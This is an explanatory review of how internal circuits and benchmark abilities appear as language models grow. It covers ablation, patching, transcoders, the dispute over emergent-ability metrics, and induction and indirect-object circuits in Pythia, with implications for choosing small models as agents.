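# How internal circuits appear as language models grow, and what this means for deploying small models as agents

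## What a circuit is and what a size threshold would mean

A language model is a program that predicts the next piece of a text. Its size is its number of parameters, the values that training adjusts, counted in millions (M) or billions (B). Developers often release families of models that share a design but differ in size. A small language model, one with fewer than about 10B parameters, costs less to run than larger models in its family. This makes it attractive for agents, which are programs that repeatedly call a language model to take actions such as storing a memory or using a tool.

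Models of different sizes in the same family can treat the same input differently. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Alibaba's Qwen-3 family. An agent has stored a fact about a user's car, and the user then mentions that they like hiking. The model must output one of four commands for the memory store: ADD, UPDATE, DELETE or NONE. The 0.6B model outputs UPDATE, which overwrites the car fact with the hiking preference, while the 8B model outputs NONE, which leaves the car fact in place. Because UPDATE is a valid command, the agent continues without an error message, and nobody notices the loss until someone asks about the car.

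The output alone doesn't show the cause. The 0.6B model may have no internal machinery for telling related facts from unrelated ones, or it may have the machinery but something else overrides it. The difference matters when choosing a model, because a better prompt might fix the second problem but would probably do little for the first.

### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and processes them in a stack of layers. Each token position has a running vector, called the residual stream, that passes through the whole stack. Attention heads move information from earlier positions to the current one. MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers transform the information at each position separately. Heads and MLP layers read from the residual stream and add their results to it.

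Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, developed this way of describing the model. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, write it as a sum:

stream after layer L = token embedding + outputs of all heads and MLP layers from layer 1 to layer L

The token embedding is the model's initial vector for the token. The formula omits normalisation, which rescales the stream before each component uses it. Because the stream is a sum, a researcher can remove or replace one component's contribution and observe the effect on later layers.

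More parameters usually mean more layers and a wider residual stream. Qwen-3 0.6B has 28 layers and 1,024 numbers per position, while the 14B model has 40 layers and 5,120 numbers. Models also differ in their type of attention, which predicts the shape of a circuit more reliably than parameter count across the six models in *Architecture, Not Scale* (2026).

### What a circuit claim asserts

Researchers work with features, which are directions or units in the model's internal activity that tend to stand for one recognisable thing, such as the colour blue or the word "accountant". They use features instead of single neurons, each of which is one number inside an MLP layer, because many neurons respond to several unrelated things.

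A circuit is a set of connected components or features that together cause a particular behaviour. Barez and colleagues define it as a part of the model's computational graph whose nodes are components or features and whose edges are the flow of information between them. A circuit is necessary if removing it damages the behaviour, and sufficient if the behaviour remains when researchers leave the circuit alone and overwrite everything outside it with activity from an unrelated or corrupted input. Circuits seldom pass both tests while staying small. According to the survey, a circuit typically explains 60–80% of the variation in the behaviour, partly because models have redundant pathways.

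In a toy example from *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) trained small transformers to continue patterns. Each prompt contains one complete example, in the pattern ABA or ABB, followed by the first two tokens of a new example. After "dog cat dog, pen cup" the right answer is "pen"; after "dog cat cat, pen cup" it is "cup". The real prompts used arbitrary tokens, drawn afresh each time, so that no particular token revealed the rule. Li and Webb found that heads in the first layer compare the third token with the two before it and write a signal for its role, A or B, that is nearly the same whatever the tokens are. In later layers, the residual stream shifts according to the rule, so that the model outputs the right one of the two new tokens. This is a circuit claim in the full sense because it identifies the parts and what each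 contributes, and predicts what will happen if someone alters them.

Probing supports a much weaker claim. A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a model's internal activity to predict a property, such as whether a word is a noun or which word will come three tokens later. High accuracy shows that the activity contains the information, but not that the model uses it, since the activity may include leftovers from earlier processing that no later layer uses. The probe may also pick up a correlated property, such as word frequency instead of part of speech, and a complex enough probe can extract a pattern from noise. Researchers can guard against this last failure by training a second probe on random labels and checking that it does worse, but such controls don't test whether the model uses the information.

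*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) gives the counterexample of a model that always outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could read many future tokens from its internal activity, yet the task doesn't require planning. The paper's subtler case is the sentence "The capital of Texas is Austin". A model may well represent Austin as soon as it has processed "Texas", and that representation may even cause it to output "Austin" two tokens later. But the representation probably plays no part in producing "is", which any sentence of this form would need, so a causal claim has to specify which output the internal state causes.

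Researchers can turn a probe into a causal test by erasing what it detects. In amnesic probing, they subtract the part of the model's activity that lies along the probe's direction, then run the rest of the model. If performance on the task drops, the model was probably using something in that direction.

### Ablation, patching and steering

Ablation generalises that idea by switching off a component or feature, setting its activity to zero or to its average, and measuring the change in output. Switching off almost any part of a model may disturb it a little, so the result needs to be compared with the effect of switching off random components. An unchanged output does not prove that the component had no role, because another pathway may have compensated for its loss.

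Activation patching replaces the activity instead of deleting it. The researcher runs the model on one input and saves the activity of a component, then runs the model on a second input and inserts the saved activity at the same place. With M as some measure of the output, such as the model's preference for the right answer over a wrong one, the effect is

effect = M(normal run) − M(run with the patched component)

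The two inputs determine what the result means. Li and Webb paired ABA examples with ABB examples and patched the activity at the last token. That token was the same in both runs, so any effect had to come from its role in the pattern. The effect appeared in three heads in the first layer.

Steering adds or scales internal activity to push the output in a chosen direction. In the pattern task, Li and Webb averaged the activity at the third token over 1,000 ABA prompts to get a vector for role A, and did the same with ABB prompts for role B. They then subtracted the A vector and added the B vector at the third token of a new ABA prompt, in every layer, without changing the text. If the model computes with an abstract role, it should answer as though it had read an ABB example. The share of prompts on which this happens, which Li and Webb call the flip rate, was close to 100% in models whose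 training data drew on 500 or more different tokens.

A successful push is evidence that the direction influences the output, but Barez and colleagues warn against concluding more than that. The added vector may change several features at once or act through a pathway the model does not normally use. A direction that works for one model or task can also fail for another.

### Transcoders, feature circuits and the causal gap

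Heads and MLP layers are coarse units, so many recent studies use transcoders to identify features within the MLP layers. A transcoder is an auxiliary network that imitates one MLP layer in two steps. An encoder turns the layer's input into a long list of feature activations, nearly all of them zero. A decoder then turns the few active features into an approximation of the layer's output. For Qwen-3 0.6B, the list has 163,840 entries, 160 for each dimension of the residual stream. Researchers label a feature by examining the texts that activate it most strongly and the output words it makes more likely. They ablate a feature by setting its entry to zero and amplify it by multiplying the entry, often by five.

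Replacing every MLP layer with a transcoder lets researchers trace how features influence each other. *Circuit Tracing* introduced this approach on an 18-layer language model, using a variant of the transcoder that spans several layers. Anthropic later released a library for tracing openly available models (*Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools*, 2025). Tracing one prompt produces a feature circuit, a graph that runs from the input tokens through the active features to the candidate outputs. Each edge's weight measures how much one feature directly raises or lowers the next. The full graph is enormous, so researchers prune it. Mao and colleagues, for instance, keep the 4,096 most influential features and then the smallest subgraph that retains 80% of the influence among them.

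The edge weights are exact, but only under a condition. The method holds two things fixed at the values they had on the original run:

- the attention patterns, meaning how much each head draws from each earlier position;
- the normalisation factors, by which the model rescales the residual stream.

With both frozen, the path from one feature to the next is linear, so simple arithmetic gives one feature's influence on the next. But a feature circuit only describes what happens to information after the attention heads have moved it. It doesn't explain why a head attended to one position rather than another. If a model solved a task mainly by changing its attention patterns, the graph could miss most of the solution. When Mao and colleagues report no detectable signal, they mean no detectable causal contribution along the MLP pathway they traced.

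Finding features that recur in many graphs does not yet show that they matter. To test that, Mao and colleagues use the causal gap. They collect 200 graphs for an operation, pick the ten features that recur most in 70% of them, and test those features on the other 60 prompts. On each prompt they ablate the ten features and record the change in the probability of the model's own top answer. They repeat this with random active features from the same layers and position, in five separate draws, and average the results. Then

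causal gap = | mean change after ablating circuit features − mean change after ablating random features |

In the operation from the car example, the 0.6B model outputs a memory command. Ablating the circuit features for this operation lowered the probability of the top answer by 0.209 on average, while ablating random features raised it by 0.050. The gap between these changes is |−0.209 − 0.050| = 0.259, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.198 to 0.321. For the operation that extracts new facts from a conversation, ablating circuit features in the same model raised the probability by 0.008, and ablating random features raised it by 0.004. That gap is 0.004, and its confidence interval includes zero.

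About a fifth of the 0.259 gap comes from the random features, whose removal happened to make the top answer more likely. Taking the absolute value also hides the sign, so features that suppress an answer could produce the same gap as features that promote it. The size of the gap also depends on the researcher's choices. For the extraction step in Qwen-3 8B, it is 0.224 with ten ablated features and 0.358 with a hundred. In the same 4B model from Google's Gemma-3 family, switching to a different set of transcoders lowered the gap for memory commands from 0.41 to 0.34. A gap clearly above zero is decent evidence that a circuit exists, but it is a poor measure of how much circuit there is, and comparing gaps between models of different sizes is even riskier.

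### Four questions about size

Talk of abilities that "emerge" with size tends to run together four questions, each of which needs its own experiment.

| Question | What the researcher varies | What the researcher measures |
|---|---|---|
| Does behaviour jump with size? | Finished models of several sizes | Task scores |
| Does behaviour jump during training? | Checkpoints (saved copies from partway through training) of one model | Task scores |
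| Is a circuit present at a given size? | Internal activity in a model of that size | Change in output after ablation, patching or steering |
| Can the method detect the circuit? | The method's settings, on an unchanged model | Whether the finding persists |

Answering one of these questions tells us little about the others. A score may jump from one model size to the next because of how it counts near misses, though researchers have long disputed this. During training, a score can also jump suddenly even when the internal change behind it is slow. The standard example is grokking, in which a small network first memorises its training examples and much later suddenly starts to solve new ones. Barez and colleagues describe how the circuit for the general solution grows gradually during the long period when test accuracy is still flat. They also cite controlled experiments in which many attention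 heads each changed smoothly but their combined effect changed sharply.

A model can also perform a task without the expected circuit. Li and Webb trained an 86M model on the pattern task with a vocabulary of only 50 tokens. When its accuracy first settled, at 95%, its flip rate was 0%. Swapping the role vectors did nothing, because the model was getting the answers right by some statistical shortcut. The flip rate rose only after about 6.5 times as many training steps. A model with 0.53M parameters, less than a hundredth of the size, had a flip rate of 96.2% by the time its accuracy settled. Li and Webb think the tiny model had no room for the shortcut and so had to learn the rule directly. It did need more steps than the larger model to solve the task. This is a toy task with two model sizes, so it gives no reason to expect a 0.6B chatbot to reason more abstractly than an 8B one. But the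 result does refute the assumption that once a model is large enough to have a circuit, every larger model that performs the task will have it too.

Training data also changed the circuit, even with the same architecture. With a vocabulary of 100 tokens, models that learned two rules had a flip rate of 5% when they reached the accuracy mark, while models that learned ten rules had a flip rate of 95%. In another experiment, Li and Webb restricted some tokens to role A and others to role B during training. When every token had a fixed role, accuracy on familiar data stayed near its maximum, but the flip rate fell to almost zero. When they reversed the roles, models with the small vocabulary failed. Two models with the same test score can therefore differ in a way that shows only when the inputs change, which is the best practical argument for examining a model's internals.

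Part of a circuit can also be present in models too small to perform the behaviour reliably. In the Qwen-3 family, Hanna and Ameisen found features for a planned word in the 4B and 8B models, and amplifying them pushed the output towards the right answer. Without amplification, only models of 14B and above succeeded consistently.

Detection is the easiest of the four to forget, because a negative result is easy to mistake for a fact about the model. If a feature circuit shows nothing at 0.6B, the transcoders for that size might just be imitating the MLP layers badly. Mao and colleagues checked this and found that the 0.6B model, with transcoders in place of its MLP layers, gave the same top answer as the original on 98.7% of prompts. Poor imitation is therefore an unlikely explanation, but there could still be a mechanism in the attention patterns, which the method freezes, or one spread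 over so many features that removing ten makes no difference.

### Why a threshold is an interval

A behavioural threshold is the interval between the largest tested model that fails a task and the smallest that passes, by a stated criterion. A circuit threshold is the interval between the largest tested model in which a stated method detects no circuit and the smallest in which it detects one. Both are intervals because researchers test only a few sizes. Mao and colleagues examined Qwen-3 at 0.6B, 4B, 8B and 14B, and detected the circuit for extracting facts at 4B but not at 0.6B. The circuit threshold is therefore 0.6B–4B, a nearly sevenfold range. This doesn't show that the circuit first appears at 4B, because it might or might not be detectable in the family's 1.7B model, which Hanna and Ameisen included in their own study.

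The interval also doesn't show how the change happens within it. The causal gap could grow steadily from 0.6B to 4B or jump somewhere in between, and two measurements can't distinguish these cases. Testing more sizes would narrow the range, but a released family usually contains one finished model per size, so an odd result at one size may be specific to that training run.

A behavioural threshold depends heavily on the pass mark. Hanna and Ameisen tested whether models output "an" where the planned word requires it. Of the five models they traced, only the 14B model got more than 80% of such cases right, so a pass mark of 80% puts the threshold between 8B and 14B. But the mid-sized models' scores rose smoothly with size, so a lower pass mark could move this interval down. Somebody deploying a model can set the pass mark at their reliability target, the success rate they require before giving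 the model the task. A threshold from a study with a lower pass mark than that will make small models look readier than they are.

Finally, the definition assumes that if a model has a circuit, larger models have it too. Li and Webb's two models violate this assumption. At the point when each learned the pattern task, the 86M-parameter model lacked the circuit and the 0.53M-parameter model had it, so the interval would start at 86M and end at 0.53M. In such a case there is no size threshold to report, and the only useful answer is a list of which models had the circuit and how each was trained.

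## Sudden gains on benchmarks and the dispute over how they were measured

The first large body of evidence for size thresholds came from benchmark scores between 2020 and 2022. OpenAI's GPT-3 family was an early case. According to *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the 175B model was reliable at two-digit arithmetic and usually right with three digits. It did much better than the next-largest model, which had 13B parameters.

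Wei, Tay and colleagues collected dozens of such cases in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022). They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, and concluded that nobody could predict such an ability by extrapolating from smaller models. On a graph of score against scale, the score stays at the level of random guessing and then rises.

"Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" uses arithmetic as one of its main examples. On a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication, GPT-3 models scored close to zero until they reached 13B parameters, and Google's LaMDA models until 68B. For four- and five-digit sums, the first GPT-3 model to succeed had 175B. The paper reports the same pattern on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. Models of about 10B or fewer scored around 25%, the score expected from guessing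 among four options, while models of 70B to 280B did substantially better.

These models are now several generations old, and even in 2022 the size needed to beat chance on a task varied between models. Wei and colleagues listed 14 tasks on which Google's PaLM 62B beat chance but the larger LaMDA 137B and GPT-3 175B did not. They suggested better training data and differences in architecture as likely reasons.

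### How a scoring rule can create a jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many of these jumps came from the scoring. Suppose that a right answer has k tokens and that the model gets each one right with probability p, independently of the others. Exact match gives credit only when every token is right, so

expected exact-match score = p^k

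An alternative is token edit distance, the number of tokens that someone would have to change, add or delete to correct the answer. If the model's answers have the right length, the expected distance is about k(1 − p). For a ten-token answer, the two measures behave very differently:

| Chance that each token is right (p) | Exact-match score (p^10) | Expected number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
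| 0.60 | 0.006 | 4 |
| 0.80 | 0.11 | 2 |
| 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.5 |

Raising p from 0.60 to 0.80 adds about ten percentage points to the exact-match score, while the smaller step from 0.80 to 0.95 adds 49.

To connect p with size, Schaeffer and colleagues assumed that a model's loss per token falls smoothly as the number of parameters N grows:

loss = (N/c)^α, with c positive and α negative

The loss is the negative logarithm of p, the probability that the model gives to the right token, so p = exp(−loss). As N increases, p rises gradually towards 1, but the exact-match score of this imaginary family stays near zero over a wide range of sizes and then climbs steeply. The power law is only for illustration, since any smooth rise in p would have a similar effect.

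A small test set makes the jump look sharper still. If a model's true score is 0.006 and it answers 100 questions, it will get all of them wrong more than half the time. The researcher then reports a score of zero, even though the model has some ability.

The independence assumption is false, as Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge. For instance, one mistake in carrying can spoil several digits. When errors cluster like this, the model gets more whole answers right than p^k predicts, so real curves should be somewhat less steep than the formula's.

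### What changed when the metric changed

Schaeffer and colleagues tested their explanation on two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition, using four GPT-3 models with 350M, 1.3B, 6.7B and 175B parameters. Under exact match, scores jumped when the answers had four or five digits. When the researchers scored the same outputs by token edit distance, performance improved steadily with model size.

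They then kept exact match and generated more test questions. Every model scored above chance, and accuracy fell roughly geometrically as the answers grew longer, as p^k predicts. This is the more convincing of the two results because the metric stayed the same. The small models had some ability, but the original tests had too few questions to detect it. Still, the evidence that the improvement is smooth is weak, because it comes from only four model sizes, with a 26-fold gap between the largest two.

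Schaeffer and colleagues also reviewed BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks and the source of many of the 2022 examples. Over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two metrics: exact match, and a multiple-choice score that gives credit only if the right option has the highest probability. That figure is weaker evidence if most of the tasks used those two metrics anyway. The researchers also created jumps on purpose in small image models, for example by giving credit only when a model classified every image in a set correctly. This shows that a metric can produce a jump by itself, but not that it produced any particular jump in a language model.

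Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of the objection, warning that exact match could hide gradual gains. They found that the loss on six BIG-Bench tasks improved at model sizes where the scores were still near chance. But they thought this explanation was incomplete, partly because three tasks still showed jumps under metrics that give partial credit, such as BLEU and ROUGE, which count overlapping words. Schaeffer and colleagues replied with simulations in which BLEU and ROUGE also change sharply when the error rate per token changes slightly.

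However, changing the metric also changes what is measured. *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2024) reports that token edit distance correlates poorly with exact match on a word-unscrambling task. Even a good forecast of edit distance is therefore a poor forecast of exact match. Edit distance can also be an odd measure of progress in arithmetic. If each digit is a token and the correct sum is 4,000, then 9,000 contains one error, while 3,999 contains four even though it is off by only 1.

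Exact match is a sensible metric when the whole answer must be right, or when one wrong step in an agent task spoils the result. In these cases the jump is real for the user, even if p rises smoothly, but the user can predict it by measuring p on smaller models.

### Scores that stay at chance

The formula p^k can't explain jumps on multiple-choice tests, where the answer is a single letter. Here the possible distortion is the cut-off: a model gets no credit for giving the right option more probability until that option overtakes the others. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore rescored LaMDA models with the Brier score, which for each question is

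Brier score = sum over the options of (predicted probability − truth)²

where truth is 1 for the right option and 0 for the rest. Lower is better. Under this continuous metric, LaMDA's jumps disappeared.

But a falling Brier score doesn't always mean that a model knows more. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) point out in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* that a model that spreads its probability equally over four options scores 0.75² + 3 × 0.25² = 0.75. A model that is confidently wrong can score as badly as 2, so it can lower its score to 0.75 just by becoming less confident, without learning which option is right.

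This may well have happened with LaMDA. On three multiple-choice tasks, Wei and colleagues found that the loss improved for both the right and wrong options, because larger models gave less extreme probabilities. The losses for right and wrong options diverged only at the size where accuracy rose. The smooth improvement at smaller sizes therefore did not mean the models were getting better at choosing the answer, which considerably weakens the rescoring result.

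In a larger experiment, Du and colleagues trained models of 1.5B, 6B and 32B parameters on the same mixture of English and Chinese text. They tested checkpoints on 12 datasets and plotted the scores against pretraining loss instead of model size. Pretraining loss is the model's average error in predicting the next token of its training text. Checkpoints with the same loss scored about the same, whatever their size.

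On eight of the datasets, scores improved from the beginning. On the other four, they stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, then began to rise. These four were MMLU, a similar Chinese exam called C-Eval, and English and Chinese versions of GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems. For the two exams, Du and colleagues also measured the probability of the right answer and the Brier score, and the turning point appeared with both.

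In their graphs, scores climb gradually once they leave chance, rather than jumping. The climb starts at a particular loss, and a model's loss depends on its training data as well as its size. Models of up to 6B parameters trained on no more than 500 billion tokens stayed near chance on all four datasets, while the 6B model in the main experiment, trained on 3 trillion tokens, rose above it. A size threshold from one model family may therefore be useless for another with a different training budget.

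The 2.2 figure does not apply to other models either, because loss depends on the training text and on how the model splits it into tokens. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) reviews later work and supports the general relationship between loss and ability as long as the pretraining data stay the same. It also cites an estimate that as few as 39% of benchmark tasks scale reliably, and concludes that choosing metrics carefully reduces this irregularity but does not remove it.

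### Fine-tuning moves the threshold

Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, asked whether models that all score at chance differ in some useful way. They used checkpoints of OpenLLaMA, an open model family, at 3B, 7B and 13B, and described the bend with a simple function:

score = A × max(E − L, 0) + B

L is the pretraining loss, B is the score at chance, and E is the loss at which improvement begins. The constant A sets how fast the score then rises.

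When the researchers fine-tuned the checkpoints, training them further on examples of a task, E moved to a higher loss, which meant that weaker models could do the task. E moved further when they used more examples. They measured this shift at several amounts of data and extrapolated back to the handful of examples in an ordinary prompt to estimate where the bend would occur without fine-tuning.

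They made this estimate using only 3B checkpoints, nearly all of which still scored at chance, and checked it against the larger models. The predicted loss was within 0.1 of the actual loss on all four benchmarks. When they withheld the stronger 3B checkpoints, the method could still predict the bend about four times ahead in training compute for MMLU and GSM8K, and about two times ahead for the other two benchmarks. This range is short, but the result counts against the claim in the 2022 definition that sudden gains cannot be predicted from small models.

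The result also matters when choosing a small model, because a threshold measured with prompts alone may overstate the size needed after fine-tuning. Snell and colleagues caution that fine-tuning may help less in agents, which have to combine many skills. They do not know why fine-tuning moves the threshold. It might speed up a change inside the model that more pretraining would have caused anyway, or it might bring out an ability the model already has.

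### One training run per size

Almost all of these graphs are based on one training run at each model size. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) instead trained small transformers from hundreds of random seeds, the numbers that determine a model's initial parameters and the order of its training data. The models learned to add numbers of up to 35 digits, and the researchers tested them on 40-digit numbers.

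At many sizes, the runs formed two clusters, one that could handle the longer sums and one that mostly could not. The share of successful runs rose gradually with size, but the most common outcome switched abruptly from failure to success. A researcher with one run per size will usually see the most common outcome.

A made-up example shows how unstable the resulting threshold can be. Suppose 30% of training runs succeed at one size, 60% at the next and 90% at the largest. A researcher who trains one model of each size will find a clean threshold between the first two sizes 38% of the time, and between the last two 25% of the time. Another 11% of the time, the smallest and largest models will succeed while the middle one fails.

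Zhao and colleagues also scored each answer by the highest loss on any of its tokens, which is a continuous measure, and the runs still fell into two clusters. Exact-match scoring therefore did not create the clusters, and individual models did differ in whether they had learned a general method of addition.

There was also a true minimum size, but it was far below the apparent threshold. Highly successful runs first appeared at three layers, or at two attention heads per layer, well below the size at which most runs succeeded. One-layer models were perfect at the lengths they had trained on but failed on longer sums, however wide they were. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval task that a transformer also can't solve without a minimum number of layers. Such limits are good counterexamples to the idea that every threshold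 is an illusion, though both tasks are artificial.

Zhao and colleagues then tested real language models, Alibaba's Qwen2.5 at 0.5B and 1.5B. Training these from scratch many times would have cost too much, so they reset the last attention layer and the output layer to random values, using 80 seeds, and trained the models further on news text mixed with MMLU questions. When MMLU made up 10% of the data, the 0.5B models' scores formed two clusters, one near 0% and the other at 25% or above. The 1.5B models all scored around chance or better.

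This evidence is weaker than that from the addition experiment. A score near 0% on a four-option test means that the model did not produce valid answers, so the split is mainly between models that learned the answer format and models that did not. The 1.5B models were also trained for five passes through the data and the 0.5B models for only two, so size may not account for the whole difference. Still, the format result suggests that part of the bend in MMLU scores may reflect learning how to answer multiple-choice questions.

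### Sudden learning within one run

The most informative addition in 2026 tracked individual prompts over the course of training. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied five sizes of Pythia, from 14M to 410M parameters, with ten seeds for each. Pythia is a family of open models with many saved checkpoints. In one task, the model saw a sequence of numbers, then most of the same sequence again, and had to supply the next number.

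All ten models succeeded at 160M and at 410M, but only some seeds succeeded at smaller sizes. Larger models also learned the task earlier on average, though the timing varied widely between seeds of the same size.

The researchers tracked the probability of the single right token, so there was no p^k effect. That probability stayed very low, then jumped between consecutive checkpoints. So the smooth rise in p that Schaeffer and colleagues assumed can fail for an individual prompt, at least during training.

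To find out what had changed, Baherwani and colleagues copied the attention patterns from the first checkpoint that succeeded into the checkpoint just before it. Replacing the patterns in 16 heads was enough to recover most of the improvement. The rest of the earlier model could already use the information once those heads attended to the right positions. The researchers chose the 16 heads by their effect on the same prompt, which probably overstates the result somewhat, but the experiment is direct evidence that learning where to attend was the bottleneck. Feature circuits would not reveal this kind of change because they freeze the attention patterns.

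### Which claims survive

The arithmetic jumps of 2022 look sharp in large part because they were scored by exact match on small test sets. The flat stretch on MMLU is harder to dismiss, because it persists under continuous metrics that account for chance. Du and colleagues tried continuous metrics only on the two multiple-choice exams, not on GSM8K, which gives credit only for a correct final answer after several steps of reasoning. The bend in GSM8K scores could still come from multiplying the chances of getting each step right.

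The amount of training data, fine-tuning and the random seed can each decide whether a model of a given size succeeds, so an ability does not belong to a particular parameter count. Larger models still tend to succeed earlier and more often, and some constructed tasks have a hard minimum model size.

Neither side can determine from scores alone what happens inside the model. A smooth curve is usually an average over many questions. If a model learns each question suddenly but at a different size, the average will still rise smoothly. Baherwani and colleagues mostly used single prompts because the model learned at slightly different moments for different prompts. A bend in the scores could reflect a new circuit, an old circuit that has become strong enough to affect the answer, or a newly learned answer format.

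Internal measurements can be ambiguous too. *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers* (2026) reports an example in Pythia-2.8B, on a task that requires using clues to put items in order. The model scored 0% for the first 10,000 training steps, 24% at step 50,000 and 50% at the end. Its internal activity on the task's prompts had already narrowed to a few directions and spread out again within the first 1,000 steps. But the 410M model went through the same early change, and its score peaked at 28% and then fell to 4%. The early change therefore can't explain why one model learned the task and the other did not.

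## Copying and name-tracking circuits across the Pythia models

Baherwani and colleagues' Pythia models suddenly learned to continue a repeated sequence. The best-understood circuit for this kind of copying is the induction head. Researchers have followed it and a circuit for keeping track of names through training at many model sizes, so we can directly compare sudden change during training with change across sizes.

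### The induction head

If a text contains token A followed by token B, and A then appears again, an induction head makes the model more likely to output B. For example, after "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", it raises the probability of "sat".

The mechanism needs two attention heads in different layers:

1. A previous-token head copies information about each token into the next position. B's position then also contains the information that A came just before it.
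2. In a later layer, the induction head acts at the second A. It attends to the position marked as coming after A and raises the probability of the token there, which is B.

A single layer can't do this, because all its heads read the residual stream before any of them writes to it. At B's position, the stream would contain information about B but not about A. Consistent with this, Elhage and colleagues found induction heads in two-layer models but not in one-layer models.

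Because A and B can be any tokens, researchers can test for the circuit with random text. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, count a head as an induction head if it does two things on a repeated sequence of random tokens: it attends to the token that came next last time, and it makes that token more likely. They followed 34 transformers through training and measured how much each one gained from having more text to read:

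in-context learning score = loss at the 500th token − loss at the 50th token

A more negative score means the model makes better use of the extra text. In every model with more than one layer, most of the improvement came within a short period early in training. Induction heads formed in the same period, and the loss curve had a visible bump there. When the researchers changed the architecture in a way that shifted when induction heads could form, the timing of the improvement shifted too.

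Ablating induction heads in small models greatly reduced in-context learning. For large models, Olsson and colleagues have mainly correlational evidence, so something else that changed while induction heads were forming could explain part of the improvement in in-context learning.

Two later studies of toy models support the causal claim. In *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024), the loss fell suddenly as the circuit formed. Once it had formed, cutting the direct link from the first layer's heads to the output lowered accuracy by only 0.01 percentage points, so those heads were not producing the answer directly. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) reduces a minimal transformer to 19 numbers. Three of them make up an induction head, and training only those three produced nearly the same fall in loss.

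### The indirect object circuit

The second circuit completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a mango to". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object, and the tempting wrong answer is "John", the subject. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, traced how GPT-2 small, a 124M model from OpenAI, does this. They found 26 heads that carry out three steps:

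1. At the second "John", duplicate-token heads attend to the first "John" and signal that the name has already appeared. Induction heads, with the help of previous-token heads, send the same signal by another route.
2. At the end of the sentence, S-inhibition heads (S for subject) read this signal and steer the next group of heads away from "John".
3. Name-mover heads attend to the remaining name, "Mary", and copy it to the output.

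Wang and colleagues identified the name-mover heads by their attention and by what each head would output if it attended fully to a given name. For the three main name-mover heads, that name was among the top five outputs more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

The circuit also has backup name-mover heads, which start copying the name only when researchers ablate the main ones.

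Published results differ widely on how well GPT-2 small performs this task. Wang and colleagues found that it gave "Mary" a higher probability than "John" on 99.3% of 100,000 prompts. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (Xu, 2026) reports 57% by the same measure and concludes that the model can't do the task. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports 79.7% accuracy. Differences in scoring may explain the 79.7%, but the gap between 99.3% and 57% must come from the prompts or the code. The 57% is probably the outlier, since a Pythia model of similar size also learns the task. Anyone who relied on it would set the size threshold for this behaviour several times too high.

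### The same circuits from 70M to 2.8B

*LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) is the main study of these circuits across model sizes. Every Pythia model in the study was trained on 300 billion tokens from the same dataset and has 154 public checkpoints. The researchers traced circuits in models from 70M to 2.8B parameters. They also tested the behaviour of the 6.9B and 12B models, where finding circuits would have taken too much compute.

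They used four tasks:

| Task | Example | Correct completion | Prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | The sentence about Mary and John | "Mary", not "John" | 70 |
| Gendered pronoun | "So Paul is such a good cook, isn't" | "he", not "she" | 70 |
| Greater-than | "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" | Any number above 32 | 200 |
| Subject–verb agreement | "The keys on the cabinet" | "are", not "is" | 200 |

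To find a circuit, Tigges and colleagues paired each prompt with a corrupted version that changes the answer, for example by making Mary the giver. They used a fast approximation of activation patching to rank the connections between components, then searched for the smallest set of connections that preserved at least 80% of the model's performance when all the others were corrupted. They then scored how strongly each head in the circuit behaved like an induction head, a name-mover head or another known type.

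All the models except the 70M model ended training with similar performance on the four tasks. They also learned each task after a similar amount of text, and beyond a certain size, extra parameters no longer made learning faster. On the greater-than task, that size was about 160M parameters. On the indirect object task, the models from 410M to 2.8B learned fastest, while the 6.9B and 12B models learned at a pace closer to the 160M model's.

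The heads appeared on a similar schedule across model sizes. In most models, induction heads formed soon after 2 billion tokens, less than 1% of the way through training, and the greater-than ability followed immediately. Name-mover heads formed between 2 and 8 billion tokens, during or just before the improvement on the indirect object task. This is good evidence that the timing depended more on the amount of training text than on the number of parameters. However, a comparison of Pythia with Qwen2.5 reported no working induction circuit in Pythia-160M.

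The individual heads changed during training. In Pythia-160M, one head became a name-mover after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped acting as one at 30 billion. Another head specialised in continuing sequences such as "Monday, Tuesday", which helps with the greater-than task. It lost this role near the end of training, just as a head in a later layer gained it. Performance held steady in both cases.

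To find out whether the algorithm had changed along with the heads, Tigges and colleagues measured three links in the indirect object circuit:

- from the name-mover heads, and heads that suppress repeated names, to the output;
- from the S-inhibition heads to the name-mover heads;
- from the induction and duplicate-token heads to the S-inhibition heads.

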